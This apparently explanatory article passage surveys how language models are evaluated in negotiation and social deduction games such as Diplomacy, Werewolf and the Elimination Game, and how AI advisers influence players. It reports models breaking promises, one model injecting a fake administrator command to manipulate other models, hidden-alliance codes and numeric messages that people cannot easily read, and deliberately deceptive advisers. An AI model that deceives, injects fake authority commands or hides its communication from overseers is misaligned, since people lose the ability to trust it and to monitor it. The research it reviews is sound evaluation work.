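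P(i wins) = λ_i / (sum of the skills of all seven players).

Every skill starts with an expected value of 1. Across 999 matches with 49 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first with a skill of 5.64, followed by GPT-5.2 with 3.10 and GPT-5.3-codex with 2.86. Against six players with a skill of 1, GPT-5.5 would win 5.64/11.64, or 48%, of its matches. It actually won 68 of 152, or 45%, compared with 14% for each of seven equal players.

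In a direct comparison, the probability that GPT-5.5 is more skilful than GPT-5.2 is 99.8%, even though their 95% intervals overlap (3.73 to 7.97 for GPT-5.5 and 2.07 to 4.57 for GPT-5.2). The probability that GPT-5.2 is more skilful than GPT-5.3-codex is only about 66%.

The rating uses only who won, so a model that loses the final gets no more credit than one that leaves in round 1. It also combines private bargaining, public speaking and voting in one number. Every match included private talks, so the ratings can't show how much those talks contributed to a win.

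Murphy also tested whether jurors favour models from their own developer, using about 1,800 final votes in matches between finalists from different developers. Jurors were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own developer (interval 4.7 to 11.8). The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists, 10.4 for Google, 7.5 for xAI and 3.7 for Anthropic, but only OpenAI's was clearly different from zero.

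The jurors saw only random names, so they can't have favoured a developer by name. They may prefer pitches that resemble their own writing. Models from one developer may also form alliances more easily in private, in which case the juror is rewarding an ally. The logs contain the private conversations, so a researcher could check whether the effect disappears among jurors who never talked to either finalist.

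The rating assumes that a model's skill is the same whoever else is playing, and favouritism violates that assumption. OpenAI supplied 11 of the 49 models, more than any other developer, so its finalists probably met jurors who favoured them more often. Favouritism can't easily explain GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.2, since both come from OpenAI, but it may have widened the gap between them and other developers' models.

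### The Elimination Game

*Elimination Game Benchmark*, by the developer lechmazur, uses a similar game with eight players and 24 models from 2024 and early 2025. Each round begins with a public statement of up to 80 words. The players then rank one another as partners for private conversation, and the program forms pairs. The pairs talk in three stages, with limits of 70, 50 and 30 words per message, before a secret vote. When two players remain, the eliminated players choose the winner.

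The log includes the public and private messages and every vote. The main score is a TrueSkill rating based on the order in which players leave. GPT-4.5 Preview and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning were practically equal, at 6.68 and 6.66, with uncertainties of about 0.3. All these models now have successors, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

The benchmark also measures how often each model betrays a partner from a private chat, and how often partners betray it. This is similar to measuring promises kept, broken down by recipient, but a player may not have promised a partner anything. If betrayal means voting against a partner, the rate also depends on how long a player survives. A player voting at random would choose a given partner 14% of the time with eight players left and 50% of the time with three. Models that often reach the last rounds will therefore look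 more treacherous unless the evaluator compares models at the same stage.

Players sometimes revealed what others had told them in private. One Claude 3.7 Sonnet player told another that a third player had just offered to take the first to the final and eliminate the second. The leak showed that the third player might be playing both sides, which neither of the others could have seen alone. In another case, a player complained that someone had passed on exact copies of its private messages. Players could also learn from who talked to whom. One suspected two others because of their "frequent pairings in private chats".

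### Promises in Diplomacy

*Diplomacy* is a board game in which up to seven powers fight over Europe before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player wins by holding 18. Players negotiate before each set of moves, then all reveal their orders at once. A unit can add its strength to another player's attack or defence, so alliances matter, but no rule enforces them. Players call the version with messages "full-press" and the version without them "no-press".

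*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) introduces software that lets ordinary language models play full-press Diplomacy. A model can write to everyone or to any players it chooses, and all players send their messages simultaneously. In the standard test, the model being tested plays 20 matches as France against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small, with three rounds of negotiation before each set of moves. Its score combines how long it survives, how many centres it holds and how early it wins. Larger models generally scored higher, with OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 at the top.

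Besides messages and orders, the researchers recorded how each player rated its relationship with every other player, from enemy to ally. They also tracked promises in eight matches for each of four models. One copy of GPT-4o picked out a promise in the negotiations, and a second copy judged whether the player kept it in its next orders. The table shows the percentage of promises that each model broke.

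| | Stay neutral | Not attack | Attack together | Support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 10.4 | 18.9 | 59.8 | 65.8 |
| **Mistral-Small** | 23.2 | 28.7 | 78.1 | 76.0 |
| **Qwen3** | 25.3 | 34.1 | 62.3 | 74.4 |
| **Kimi K2** | 29.9 | 49.3 | 61.6 | 71.8 |

Overall, Gemini broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi broke 51.2%, mainly because Kimi was much less reliable when it promised to leave another player alone. Kimi also made far more promises to attack together, which are hard to keep, but this explains little of the difference. If Kimi had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, it would still have broken about 48%.

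All four models broke promises of help more often than promises of restraint. Duffy and colleagues think the models may recognize which promises would most limit their strategic freedom and break those. Incompetence may also explain the difference, because a player can stay neutral by doing nothing but must give the right unit the correct order at the right time to support an ally. The researchers count a failure to act as a broken promise, and the game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid.

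The measure can also miss the double-dealing that private channels allow. If the judge found several promises, the researchers kept only the one it identified with the most confidence, so they could record a promise to Germany and miss a contradictory one to England. They do report that models broke more promises to their immediate neighbours, a first step towards measuring reliability by recipient.

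To check the judge, the researchers compared three copies of GPT-4o on 50 messages, and the copies agreed in 84% of cases. The copies differed only in temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Their agreement shows how consistent GPT-4o is, but all three could share the same mistakes, so a comparison with human readers would be a better test.

Messages can also work in ways that have little to do with diplomacy. In a separate experiment, Duffy and colleagues had models playing Turkey try to win over players who regarded it as an enemy. One method was to insert a fake administrator's command ordering the recipient to obey. Against Mistral-Small, this improved the recipient's attitude in 31% of cases, compared with 11% for lying. If a private channel changes how players vote or move, the evaluator needs to read the messages before crediting the sender with skilful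 negotiation.

### What the wolves know

In Werewolf, a secret minority of wolves kills one player each night, and the whole group votes someone out each day. The rules reserve the private channel for the wolves, who use it at night. Everyone knows that the wolves talk, but only the wolves know which players are wolves.

Foaster ran a version of Werewolf with two wolves and four villagers. One villager, the Seer, can check a player's role each night, and another, the Witch, can save the wolves' victim once. Every pair of models played ten matches, with one model controlling the wolves and the other the villagers. The log pairs each public statement with the player's private thoughts and records each player's intended vote before and after every speech.

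Foaster rates every model separately as wolf and as villager, which distinguishes the ability to deceive from the ability to resist deception. GPT-5 had the highest wolf rating, 1508, ahead of Grok 4 Fast at 1242. A wolf rating still combines how well a model coordinates with a copy of itself at night and how well it persuades other players by day.

Werewolf is well suited to measuring leaks. If the Witch saves the victim, the group learns only that nobody died, so only the wolves and the Witch know who the victim was. In one match, a Kimi K2 wolf called Hugo asked in public why the wolves had chosen Alice. Alice noticed that he shouldn't have known this, and Hugo escaped for a while by claiming to be the Witch. A Gemini 2.5 Pro wolf made the same mistake by saying "We now know that was Diana", and the GPT-5 villagers voted him out.

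Foaster describes such slips as a typical weakness of both models but does not give a rate. An evaluator could count the nights on which the wolves knew a secret name, then calculate the percentage after which a wolf revealed it. In games without a built-in secret, the evaluator could give one player an invented fact, such as a code number, and search the public messages for it.

Bauer (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, reports similar leaks in Secret Hitler, in which a secret minority of fascists tries to take over a parliament. Models often revealed hidden information by accident and failed to keep up deceptions, and their games were about 40% shorter than human players' games. The models included Llama 3.1 70B from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

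### Closing the channel or opening it to everyone

Reading private messages shows what players tried to do with them. To find out whether private messaging changed the result, an evaluator has to run the same game without it. Making the conversations public tests whether secrecy matters, and replacing the messages with irrelevant text tests whether players respond to their content or just to receiving a message.

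Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPIN-Bench*, compared Diplomacy with and without negotiation. In matches with four players, the older models o1, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo had these results, with the figure for play without negotiation first:

| | Supply centres | Successful moves | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o1** | 17 → 10 | 70% → 85% | 44% → 83% |
| **GPT-4o** | 15 → 17 | 55% → 62% | 33% → 37% |
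| **GPT-4-turbo** | 7 → 8 | 47% → 66% | 14% → 36% |

A larger share of o1's moves and attacks succeeded when it could negotiate, which is hard to reconcile with Yao and colleagues' suggestion that intense social interaction disrupted its planning. The model may have attacked less because it had made peace, or its rivals may have used the messages to unite against it.

They also had o1 grade 1,991 messages on criteria such as whether others accepted a proposal and whether it benefited both sides. By these grades, o1 had the highest acceptance rate, at 65%, compared with 36% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. An independent judge would be better, because o1 graded its own messages as well as its rivals'.

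Duffy and colleagues made a similar comparison with o3 and Kimi K2. Without messages, o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi (p = 0.021), but with messages the gap was only 0.65 points (p = 0.79). They had expected the gap to shrink because o3 kept good relations with other players, which might have made it less likely to take their territory. However, finding a significant gap only without messages doesn't show that messages changed the gap. The p-values imply a standard error of roughly 2.8 points for the 2.45-point change, so the change could easily be due to chance.

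Both comparisons remove public as well as private messages, so they test the effect of communication in general. The Elimination Game has a version with only public statements, which comes closer to isolating the effect of private messages. But lechmazur ranks the models separately in each version, and the ratings only compare models with one another. If private messages made every model betray others twice as often, the ranking might not change. Betrayal rates from both versions would be more informative.

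*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) tests public and private messages separately. Groups of models cooperated 59% of the time without communication, 70% with private messages only, and 92% with public messages, whether or not they could also talk in private. But private messages lowered Gemini's cooperation rate from 55.5% to 31.5%. The paper's explanation is that private messages lead to side deals and promises that nobody can enforce, while public messages create norms that the group follows.

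Public and private messages differ in how many players they reach as well as in secrecy. To isolate the effect of secrecy, an evaluator could keep the same pairs of players and the same number of messages, but let the other players read the transcripts.

A secret channel can also be added to an existing game. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), two competing players get one only if both agree. The channel changes only what those two can see, not the payoffs or the other players' information, so any later difference in the other players' behaviour must come from what the pair does. But pairs that accept the offer may already be more willing to collude, so the right comparison is with willing pairs who don't receive the channel.

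*Colosseum* (2026) uses a control group without the secret channel. It measures collusion by the advantage that the pair gains through its actions and by a judge's rating, from 0 to 5, of the pair's messages. Using both measures is sensible because two players can plot without success, or help each other without discussing it.

### When players may only send numbers

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, tested what happens when players can't use words. Two copies of GPT-4o, each with an assigned cooperative or selfish personality, played four simple games, either once or for ten rounds. The researchers compared these kinds of message:

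- no message at all
- ordinary English
- ten numbers, with the instruction to use them to communicate
- ten numbers, with no stated purpose
- ten random numbers inserted by the program

The random numbers are an example of irrelevant content in a channel. Each numerical condition had one version with decimal numbers and one with hexadecimal numbers, which use the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F. Each pairing of personalities played 50 single-round matches and 20 ten-round matches per condition.

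Buscemi and colleagues first measured how predictable the numbers were, using normalised entropy, which is 0 if a player always sends the same number and 1 if all numbers are equally common. In single rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the entropy was 0.39 for decimal numbers meant as communication, 0.96 for numbers with no purpose and 0.98 for random numbers. The order was the same in the other games. They conclude that the players developed a structured code that people can't easily interpret.

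In the single-round version of all four games, the most common decimal number in the messages was the payoff each player gets if both cooperate, such as 4 in the Stag Hunt. The players may have been proposing cooperation or copying numbers from the rules. Low entropy can't distinguish the two, and it doesn't show that a message carries information. A player who sends 4 before every move, whatever the move, has an entropy of 0 but tells the other player nothing about what it will do.

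A better measure is the mutual information between a message *m* and the sender's next action *a*,

I = Σ p(m, a) × log [ p(m, a) / (p(m) × p(a)) ],

summed over all combinations. It is 0 if the message says nothing about the action. To see whether the receiver uses the message, an experimenter could swap messages between matches and check whether play changes.

The effects on play were modest. In single rounds of the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs with one cooperative and one selfish player cooperated less when they exchanged decimal numbers as communication, and also when they used English. Random numbers did not have this effect. Between two selfish players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, English increased cooperation, while numbers did not. (The payoffs printed for a third game, Snowdrift, are actually those of a Prisoner's Dilemma, so its results are hard to interpret.)

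The researchers compared how cooperation changed over ten rounds in each condition with how it changed when players used English. The correlation was 0.49 for decimal numbers meant as communication, 0.44 for no messages, and 0.38 for the hexadecimal version. If the numbers had replaced ordinary conversation, their correlations should have been well above 0.44.

A follow-up from October 2026 with the same main title, *When Numbers Start Talking*, covers more models and also finds that English affects play more reliably than numbers do. In the Stag Hunt, one model's mixed pairs cooperated 37% of the time when they used English and more than 81% of the time in the other conditions.

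The two studies show that GPT-4o produces patterned numbers when told to use numbers to communicate, and that this sometimes changes its play. They give little evidence that the players used the numbers to coordinate, and no evidence that models would invent such a code unprompted. The instruction to communicate might itself have affected play, as the mere existence of a message channel apparently did in Chupilkin's war game.

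Players can also communicate through their moves. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that players in Gunboat Diplomacy, a version of Diplomacy that forbids all conversation, sometimes make a move mainly to show what they intend. Players in such a game can therefore still signal to each other when an evaluator turns off messages.

Players can also use private messages to agree on a code that would still work in public. In the Elimination Game, a Claude 3.5 Haiku player proposed hiding an alliance behind metaphors in both public and private messages, and later spoke of a "knight's strategy" and its "chess board" positioning. If an evaluator closed the private channel halfway through such a match, the partners could keep using their code in public. Running the game without private talks from the start would prevent this.

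## Advisers and how their influence is measured

An adviser can affect the result only through the player it advises. The experimenter decides whether the adviser sees only the rules or also the history, the player's messages and the player's intended move. The adviser's goal may be to help the player win, to make the player lose, or to earn a commission whenever the player picks a particular option. The player may be told this goal, only the probability of each possible goal, or nothing about it. The adviser may speak once before the match, in every round, or only when the player asks.

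If the program carries out every recommendation automatically, the adviser is in effect the player, like the mediators that Tewolde and colleagues tested. This design measures how well the adviser plays, but not how much influence it has.

### Advice taken, moves changed, points gained

Suppose that an adviser recommends cooperating in 100 rounds and the player cooperates in 80 of them. The player took the advice 80% of the time. But if it would have cooperated in 70 of those rounds anyway, the advice added only ten cooperative moves. And if the opponent always defects, each of those ten moves cost the player a point, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each of these three questions needs its own control:

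| Question | Control |
|---|---|
| **Did the player take the advice?** | In some rounds, record the recommendation without showing it, to see how often the player agrees by coincidence |
| **Did the advice change the move?** | In identical situations, recommend one move to half of the players and a different move to the rest |
| **Did the advice improve the payoff?** | Play more matches against the same opponent with neutral text of the same length in place of the advice |

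An experimenter can also ask for the player's intended move before the advice arrives, though a player that has stated an intention may stick to it. The experimenter needs to compare payoffs over whole matches, because a changed move in round 2 can affect every later round.

### When the adviser is a copy of the player

Liu and colleagues gave each of their six models another copy of itself as an adviser. Before a 30-round match, the player and adviser had two question-and-answer exchanges, with at most 50 words per message. The conversation stayed in the player's prompt for every round. The table shows the mean level on the level-k scale and the average points per round, both without any history in the prompt.

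| | Level, no adviser | Level, adviser | Points, no adviser | Points, adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 1.10 | 0.60 | 2.27 | 2.55 |
| **Gemini 1.5 Pro** | 1.05 | 0.57 | 2.26 | 2.28 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 0.66 | 0.95 | 2.17 | 2.39 |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 0.74 | 0.30 | 2.12 | 2.40 |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 1.13 | 0.54 | 2.06 | 2.47 |
| **Qwen-max** | 0.68 | 0.27 | 2.05 | 2.37 |

With the adviser, the estimated level-k reasoning level fell for five of the six models, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the adviser harms strategic reasoning. They suggest that the models may have adopted cooperative but suboptimal suggestions. Yet all six models earned more points. Both results would make sense if the advice led both players to cooperate more, since the level-k fit treats cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as random choice or error. Separate results for each type of game would test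 this.

Both players in every match had an adviser, so a model may have earned more because advice changed how its opponent played. Advising only one player would show whether the advice helps the player who receives it.

The experiment can't show whether the advice itself lowered the levels, because it has no condition with neutral added text. The adviser had no information to give that the player lacked, but the conversation lengthened the prompt and let the player reason in writing, whereas the baseline prompt allowed it to answer only with a number. Three further conditions would separate these influences: a conversation about an unrelated game, notes of the same length that the player writes alone, and the original conversation with the recommended moves swapped.

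The printed prompts also make it unclear who was advising whom. In them, the adviser is told to help "your advisor" and asked what it would like to say to him. In the version with history, the player and adviser get identical prompts, so each model reads that the other is its adviser. Unless these are misprints, the conversations were between two players asking each other for help.

In that version, the two talked after every ten rounds and could see the full record. All six models reached lower levels and earned fewer points than with the history alone. GPT-4o mini's points fell the most, from 2.52 to 2.12. The same kind of adviser was therefore associated with higher payoffs when players had no history and lower payoffs when they did.

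If the fit allows levels up to 4 instead of 3, Qwen's level rises from 0.73 to 1.14 with an adviser. GPT-4o's level falls with an adviser under either limit.

### Advising people in Diplomacy

*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) introduces Pholus, an adviser for people playing Diplomacy. Pholus runs Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy program, and shows its moves and messages to the player as suggestions. The researchers collected 1,070 player turns from 12 games with 41 human players. Cicero also played in these games and won eight.

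In every turn, the program randomly gave each player no advice, suggested messages, suggested moves, or both. It updated the advice whenever the player sent a message. Novices, who had never played Diplomacy before, accepted far more suggested moves than experienced players did:

| | Suggested moves accepted | Suggested messages accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **Novices** | 32.6% of 872 | 6.3% of 1,413 |
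| **Experienced players** | 6.4% of 2,807 | 3.4% of 2,912 |

These rates leave out partial and coincidental agreement. At the start of a turn, novices' own moves matched on average 80% of the moves that Pholus suggested, and the two sets were identical in 46% of cases. By the end of the turn, after players had negotiated, the overlap had dropped by about 10% and identical sets by 8%. An evaluator who looked only at the final moves would see strong compliance, although novices had moved away from the advice. Part of the initial overlap may also arise because Pholus takes account of the player's earlier messages and the moves already entered.

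Experienced players reported that the advice often matched what they were already going to do, so they may have had little new advice to accept. Similarly, a message that resembles a suggestion doesn't prove that the suggestion influenced the player. When Pholus suggested "bounce in Galicia again?", one player wrote "Do you want to bounce in Galicia again?" Gu and colleagues found many such pairs, but some players would have sent a similar message anyway. Comparing players' messages with suggestions hidden from them would show how many.

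The researchers measured the benefit of advice with a regression that predicted how many supply centres a player gained or lost each turn. Having no advice was associated with a loss of about 0.05 centres per turn, or one centre in 20 turns. Suggested moves alone were associated with a slight gain, suggested moves and messages together with the largest gain, and suggested messages alone with a loss. With data from only 12 games, effects this small may well be due to chance.

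Gu and colleagues conclude that advice brings novices up to the level of experienced players. However, the regression they describe has one effect for advice and another for experience, so it assumes that advice helps both groups equally and can't show that novices gained more.

They also report that novices received both kinds of advice in five games and that only one player was eliminated early, instead of the usual three or four. In the other four games, novices finished with more centres than they had at the start. But the type of advice changed from turn to turn, so no novice played a whole game without help for comparison. A novice may also use a suggestion from Pholus several turns later, when the program shows no advice. Comparing turns would then understate the benefit, but assigning advice for whole games would capture it.

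Rejecting advice can also be the better choice. A player controlling Italy had taken Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it. Pholus suggested deflecting Russia's complaint with excuses. The player instead asked Turkey for support and kept Warsaw.

### Advisers who want the player to lose

Pholus tried to help, even when its advice was poor. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes a game in which some advisers were secretly hostile. Three people advised the player, Alex A, in a game against the chess program Komodo 12. Zane gave honest advice, while the other two tried to make Alex lose. Someone else had assigned the roles at random and told the advisers in private. According to a related post, *AI debate*, the aim was to test how easily someone can fool a person who understands chess less well. That post offers readers a smaller version, with a written debate between two imaginary AIs,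 one of them deceptive.

In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues propose using machine learning to create some advisers that serve the player's interests and others that give deceptively bad advice. The player would not know which kind they had.

The share of advice taken is a poor measure of a hostile adviser's success, because one blunder can lose a chess game and the adviser can recommend good moves for most of the game to gain trust. But the harm done by a single piece of advice is easy to measure in chess. If the player writes down a move before hearing the advisers, a strong chess program can compare it with the move the player finally makes.

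A loss would not prove that the deception worked, because Komodo might have won anyway. To test that, the same player would also have to face the same opponent without advisers and with three honest ones. The comparison with honest advisers matters because hostile advisers can either talk the player into a bad move or make the player too suspicious to follow good advice.

### Trust over many rounds

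*Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026) studies how such suspicion develops. In its adviser–guesser game, a hidden pot is either blue or red and stays the same for the match. Three of its five balls have the pot's colour. In each round, the adviser draws three balls, putting each one back, and then recommends a colour to the guesser. The guesser chooses a colour and learns only at the end of the match how many guesses were right.

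An unbiased adviser earns points when the guess is correct. A biased adviser earns points whenever the guesser picks one particular colour, regardless of the pot. The guesser knows how likely each type is, but not which type is giving the advice.

A simplified version shows how a guesser should reason. Suppose half of all advisers are honest and pass on a new signal each round that is right 70% of the time. A quarter always recommend red and a quarter always recommend blue. An honest adviser makes five identical recommendations only if all five signals are right or all five are wrong, which has a probability of 0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵ = 0.17. A biased adviser always does. After five identical recommendations, the probability that the adviser is honest is therefore

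(0.5 × 0.17) / (0.5 × 0.17 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.15.

It has fallen from 50% to about 15%, but the advice is still worth following:

| Identical recommendations so far | Adviser is honest | Recommendation is right |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 50% | 60% |
| **2** | 37% | 63% |
| **3** | 27% | 62% |
| **4** | 20% | 59% |
| **5** | 15% | 57% |

A biased adviser is right half the time by luck, and an honest one who has repeated the same answer five times is almost certainly right, so a guesser with no other information should follow the recommendation. A guesser who has also drawn one ball, which matches the pot's colour 60% of the time, should choose the ball's colour if it differs from the recommendation.

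Now suppose the adviser recommends red and then blue. No biased adviser in this example would do that, so the adviser must be honest. But the two signals cancel out, and the guesser knows no more about the pot than at the start. The dilemma in the paper's title is that an adviser looks biased after repeating advice and uninformed after changing it.

The calculation assumes that both colours are equally likely, that biased advisers don't behave strategically, and that honest advisers report only their latest signal. If honest advisers instead recommend the colour with the most signals so far, and repeat their previous recommendation after a tie, they produce long runs of one colour more often. The probability that an adviser is honest after five identical recommendations is then about 41%.

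Real advisers were closer to the first version. Unbiased human advisers recommended the majority colour of the three balls they had just drawn 89.5% of the time. However, biased human advisers also changed their recommendation, on average 2.88 times in ten rounds, compared with 3.66 times for unbiased ones. The difference was not statistically significant. A long run of one colour is therefore weaker evidence about a real adviser than the calculation suggests, and a change doesn't prove honesty.

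Kamijo and colleagues ran the game with 262 participants. When the adviser was a person who might be biased and guessers drew no balls, guessers followed the advice about 75% of the time, although theory predicts that they always would. They were less likely to follow a recommendation that had just changed, and they also became less likely to follow one the longer it stayed the same. When guessers knew that the adviser was unbiased, repetition no longer made them less likely to follow the advice, but changes still did. Letting guessers draw a ball of their own each round helped them reject wrong advice, and there was no sign that they guessed the pot correctly less often.

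Participants also tended to follow advice from a simple computer program more often than advice from a person, by about 6 percentage points (standard error 3.5). The researchers conclude that automated advice may ease the dilemma. The dilemma remained, however, because people still resisted changed recommendations from a program that might be biased.

The program also differed from the human advisers in ways unrelated to being a machine. Participants knew its exact rule, including a 10% chance of error. They played 20 rounds with it, but only 10 with human advisers who might be biased. A human adviser who had to follow the same published rule would make a fairer comparison.

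An experimenter could put a language model in the guesser's place and use a scripted adviser. The experimenter would then know how much trust the adviser deserves in every round, and could see whether the model trusts the adviser too much or too little.

### One adviser for many players

Advice has different effects when the same adviser serves players who meet each other. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case with a mathematical model in which a few AI providers each advise a known share of a large population. Clients meet at random, always follow their provider's advice, and don't know who advises the other player. Each provider aims to maximise its own clients' total payoff.

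If every provider advises only one side of the game, such as only buyers or only sellers, the equilibria are the same as without advisers. They can change when a provider advises both sides. In one example, a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets −2 points if both cooperate and −4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −5. One provider advises 90% of players in each role and another advises 10%.

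The large provider's clients mostly meet each other. Two of them lose 4 points between them if both cooperate, 5 if only one does, and 8 if neither does, so the large provider tells all its clients to cooperate. The small provider's clients mostly meet the large provider's clients, who cooperate, so the small provider tells its clients to defect. On average, the large provider's clients get 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3 points and the small provider's clients get 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4.

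A large share is a disadvantage in this game but an advantage in some others. If three players each choose between two options and the majority shares a prize, the larger provider's clients do better because they usually form the majority. Shaki and colleagues also construct a ten-player game in which the prize goes to a group of exactly four who choose the same number, so a provider advising four players does better per client than one advising five.

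When the game repeats, providers can sustain cooperation by punishing one another. Shaki and colleagues prove that if providers care enough about the future, they can get arbitrarily close to any achievable result that gives each provider more than the others could limit it to. Each provider might still gain a tiny amount by deviating.

The main difficulty in the proof is finding out whom to punish, because providers see how many clients defected but not who advised them. The proof solves this by having providers take turns being under review. The provider under review deviates rarely, at random and without warning. If another provider deviates in the same round, there are more defections than the reviewed provider could have caused alone. This clears the reviewed provider, and the review moves on to the next one. If deviations are too frequent but the number of defections never exceeds what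 the reviewed provider could have caused alone, the other providers punish it.

Shaki and colleagues present this as a possible future rather than a description of current systems, which mostly try to help each user individually. It is also a strong assumption that players always follow the advice, since experienced Diplomacy players accepted only 6.4% of the moves Pholus suggested. An experimenter could test whether a language model behaves like such a provider by having it advise both players in every match, telling it that it advises both in only half of the matches, and comparing the players' combined payoff between the two halves.

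### When the player can't check the advice

A player may also need to decide whether to rely on advice of unknown quality. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a player whose opponent is a no-regret learner. Such an opponent learns from experience and, over a long match, does about as well on average as if it had always used its best single action. The adviser supplies either a prediction of the opponent's payoffs or a program that simulates the opponent's behaviour.

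One of their examples has two actions per player. Your points come first:

| | Opponent chooses 1 | Opponent chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **You choose 1** | 0, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **You choose 2** | 1, −5 | −10, −1 |

(The paper prints the opponent's payoffs with its own actions as rows, which is the only reading that fits the solution given there.)

You want to choose action 2 as often as possible while the opponent still chooses action 1. If you choose action 1 with probability *p*, the opponent expects 8*p* − 5 points from action 1 and 2*p* − 1 from action 2, so it does at least as well with action 1 when *p* is at least 2/3. You do best by choosing action 1 two thirds of the time, which earns you 1/3 of a point per round. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg strategy, the best strategy to commit to when the opponent will respond to it.

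The adviser in the example slightly misjudges the opponent's payoffs and recommends *p* = 0.7, so you earn 0.30 points instead of 0.33. If a similar error in the other direction led it to recommend *p* = 0.6, the opponent would switch to action 2 and you would lose 4 points per round. Handina and colleagues therefore judge advice by how much following it changes the player's payoff, not by how accurate the predicted numbers are.

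Good advice can greatly reduce the number of rounds a player needs to find a nearly optimal strategy. Against some learners, this number grows exponentially with the number of actions. In the games studied, access to an accurate enough simulator reduces this to polynomial growth.

A player whose advice may be wrong wants to be guaranteed nearly the Stackelberg payoff when the advice is good and no regret when it is bad. In games with two actions each, the player can have both guarantees if the opponent adapts quickly enough. The player tries strategies slightly to either side of the recommended one and checks whether the opponent responds differently to them. In larger games, Handina and colleagues prove that no method can give both guarantees against every no-regret learner. Even against learners that adapt quickly, checking the advice can take as many rounds as finding a good strategy without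 it.

They do find a weaker guarantee. Against an opponent that adapts quickly, a player can use the advice and still do at least as well as in some outcome that two no-regret learners might settle into, and sometimes better. In a simulation of park rangers and elephant poachers, their method benefited from correct advice and switched to a safer strategy when the advice was wrong. The impossibility result concerns the worst possible opponent, so it doesn't rule out similar success against many ordinary ones.

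## When a fixed script produces the same moves as a strategy

Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in all ten rounds of a match, and so do two players who always cooperate. The records are identical, although only the tit-for-tat players would have punished a defection, so a perfect record of cooperation doesn't show that the players were responding to each other. Chupilkin's war game has a similar problem, since most matches either ended in round 1 or stayed peaceful.

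### One planted defection

An experimenter can tell such players apart by planting a defection. Suppose the opponent is a program that cooperates in every round except round 4. With C for cooperation and D for defection, the moves are:

| | Rounds 1–3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Rounds 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponent** | C C C | D | C | C | C C C C |
| **Always cooperate** | C C C | C | C | C | C C C C |
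| **Tit for tat** | C C C | C | D | C | C C C C |
| **Grim** | C C C | C | D | D | D D D D |

Round 5 shows whether the player punishes the defection at all, and round 6 shows whether it forgives.

A single match can't rule out a script, because a script could happen to defect right after the opponent does. The experimenter should therefore have the opponent defect in a randomly chosen round of some matches and cooperate throughout the others. A tit-for-tat player will defect in the round after the opponent's defection, and will always cooperate in the matches without one.

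The moves look different if the experimenter overrules a real player instead of programming the opponent. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and the program changes one player's move in round 4 to defection, each player keeps copying the other's last move, so they take turns defecting until the match ends. That one change lowers the cooperation rate over ten rounds from 100% to 65%, though neither player changed its strategy.

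*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* tests a bigger change by replacing the opponent's whole strategy halfway through a match. In its results table, models took 3.7 rounds on average to adjust and ten human participants took 5.4, but its introduction reports that models adapted more slowly than people. The measure is also doubtful because it counts the rounds until a player recovers, and going back to cooperating is a mistake if the opponent has switched to always defecting.

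### Reaction rules as four probabilities

Many strategies depend only on the previous round. Such a strategy consists of a probability of cooperating in round 1 and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In the table below, CD means that the player cooperated and the other player defected. All six strategies cooperate in round 1. The last two columns show the player's moves in rounds 5 to 8 against a program that defects only in round 4 and against one that defects only in rounds 4 and 5.

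| | CC | CD | DC | DD | One defection | Two defections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | C C C C | C C C C |
| **Repeat my last move** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | C C C C | C C C C |
| **Tit for tat** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | D C C C | D D C C |
| **Forgiver** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | D C C C | D C C C |
| **Grim** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | D D D D | D D D D |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | D D D D | D C C C |

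Forgiver defects only after the other player has exploited it. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after 1 or 0.

If both players cooperate in every round, CD, DC and DD never occur, so the record contains no information about three of the four probabilities. Even if each of those three can only be 0 or 1, eight different rules fit the record, including all six in the table.

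After one planted defection, tit for tat and Forgiver still make the same moves, because they differ only after mutual defection, which hasn't happened yet. Two planted defections in a row separate them, but Forgiver then makes the same moves as win-stay, lose-shift. Running both tests identifies every rule in the table except the first two. To separate those, the experimenter has to change the player's own move to a defection. A player that always cooperates will go back to cooperating, while one that repeats its last move will keep defecting.

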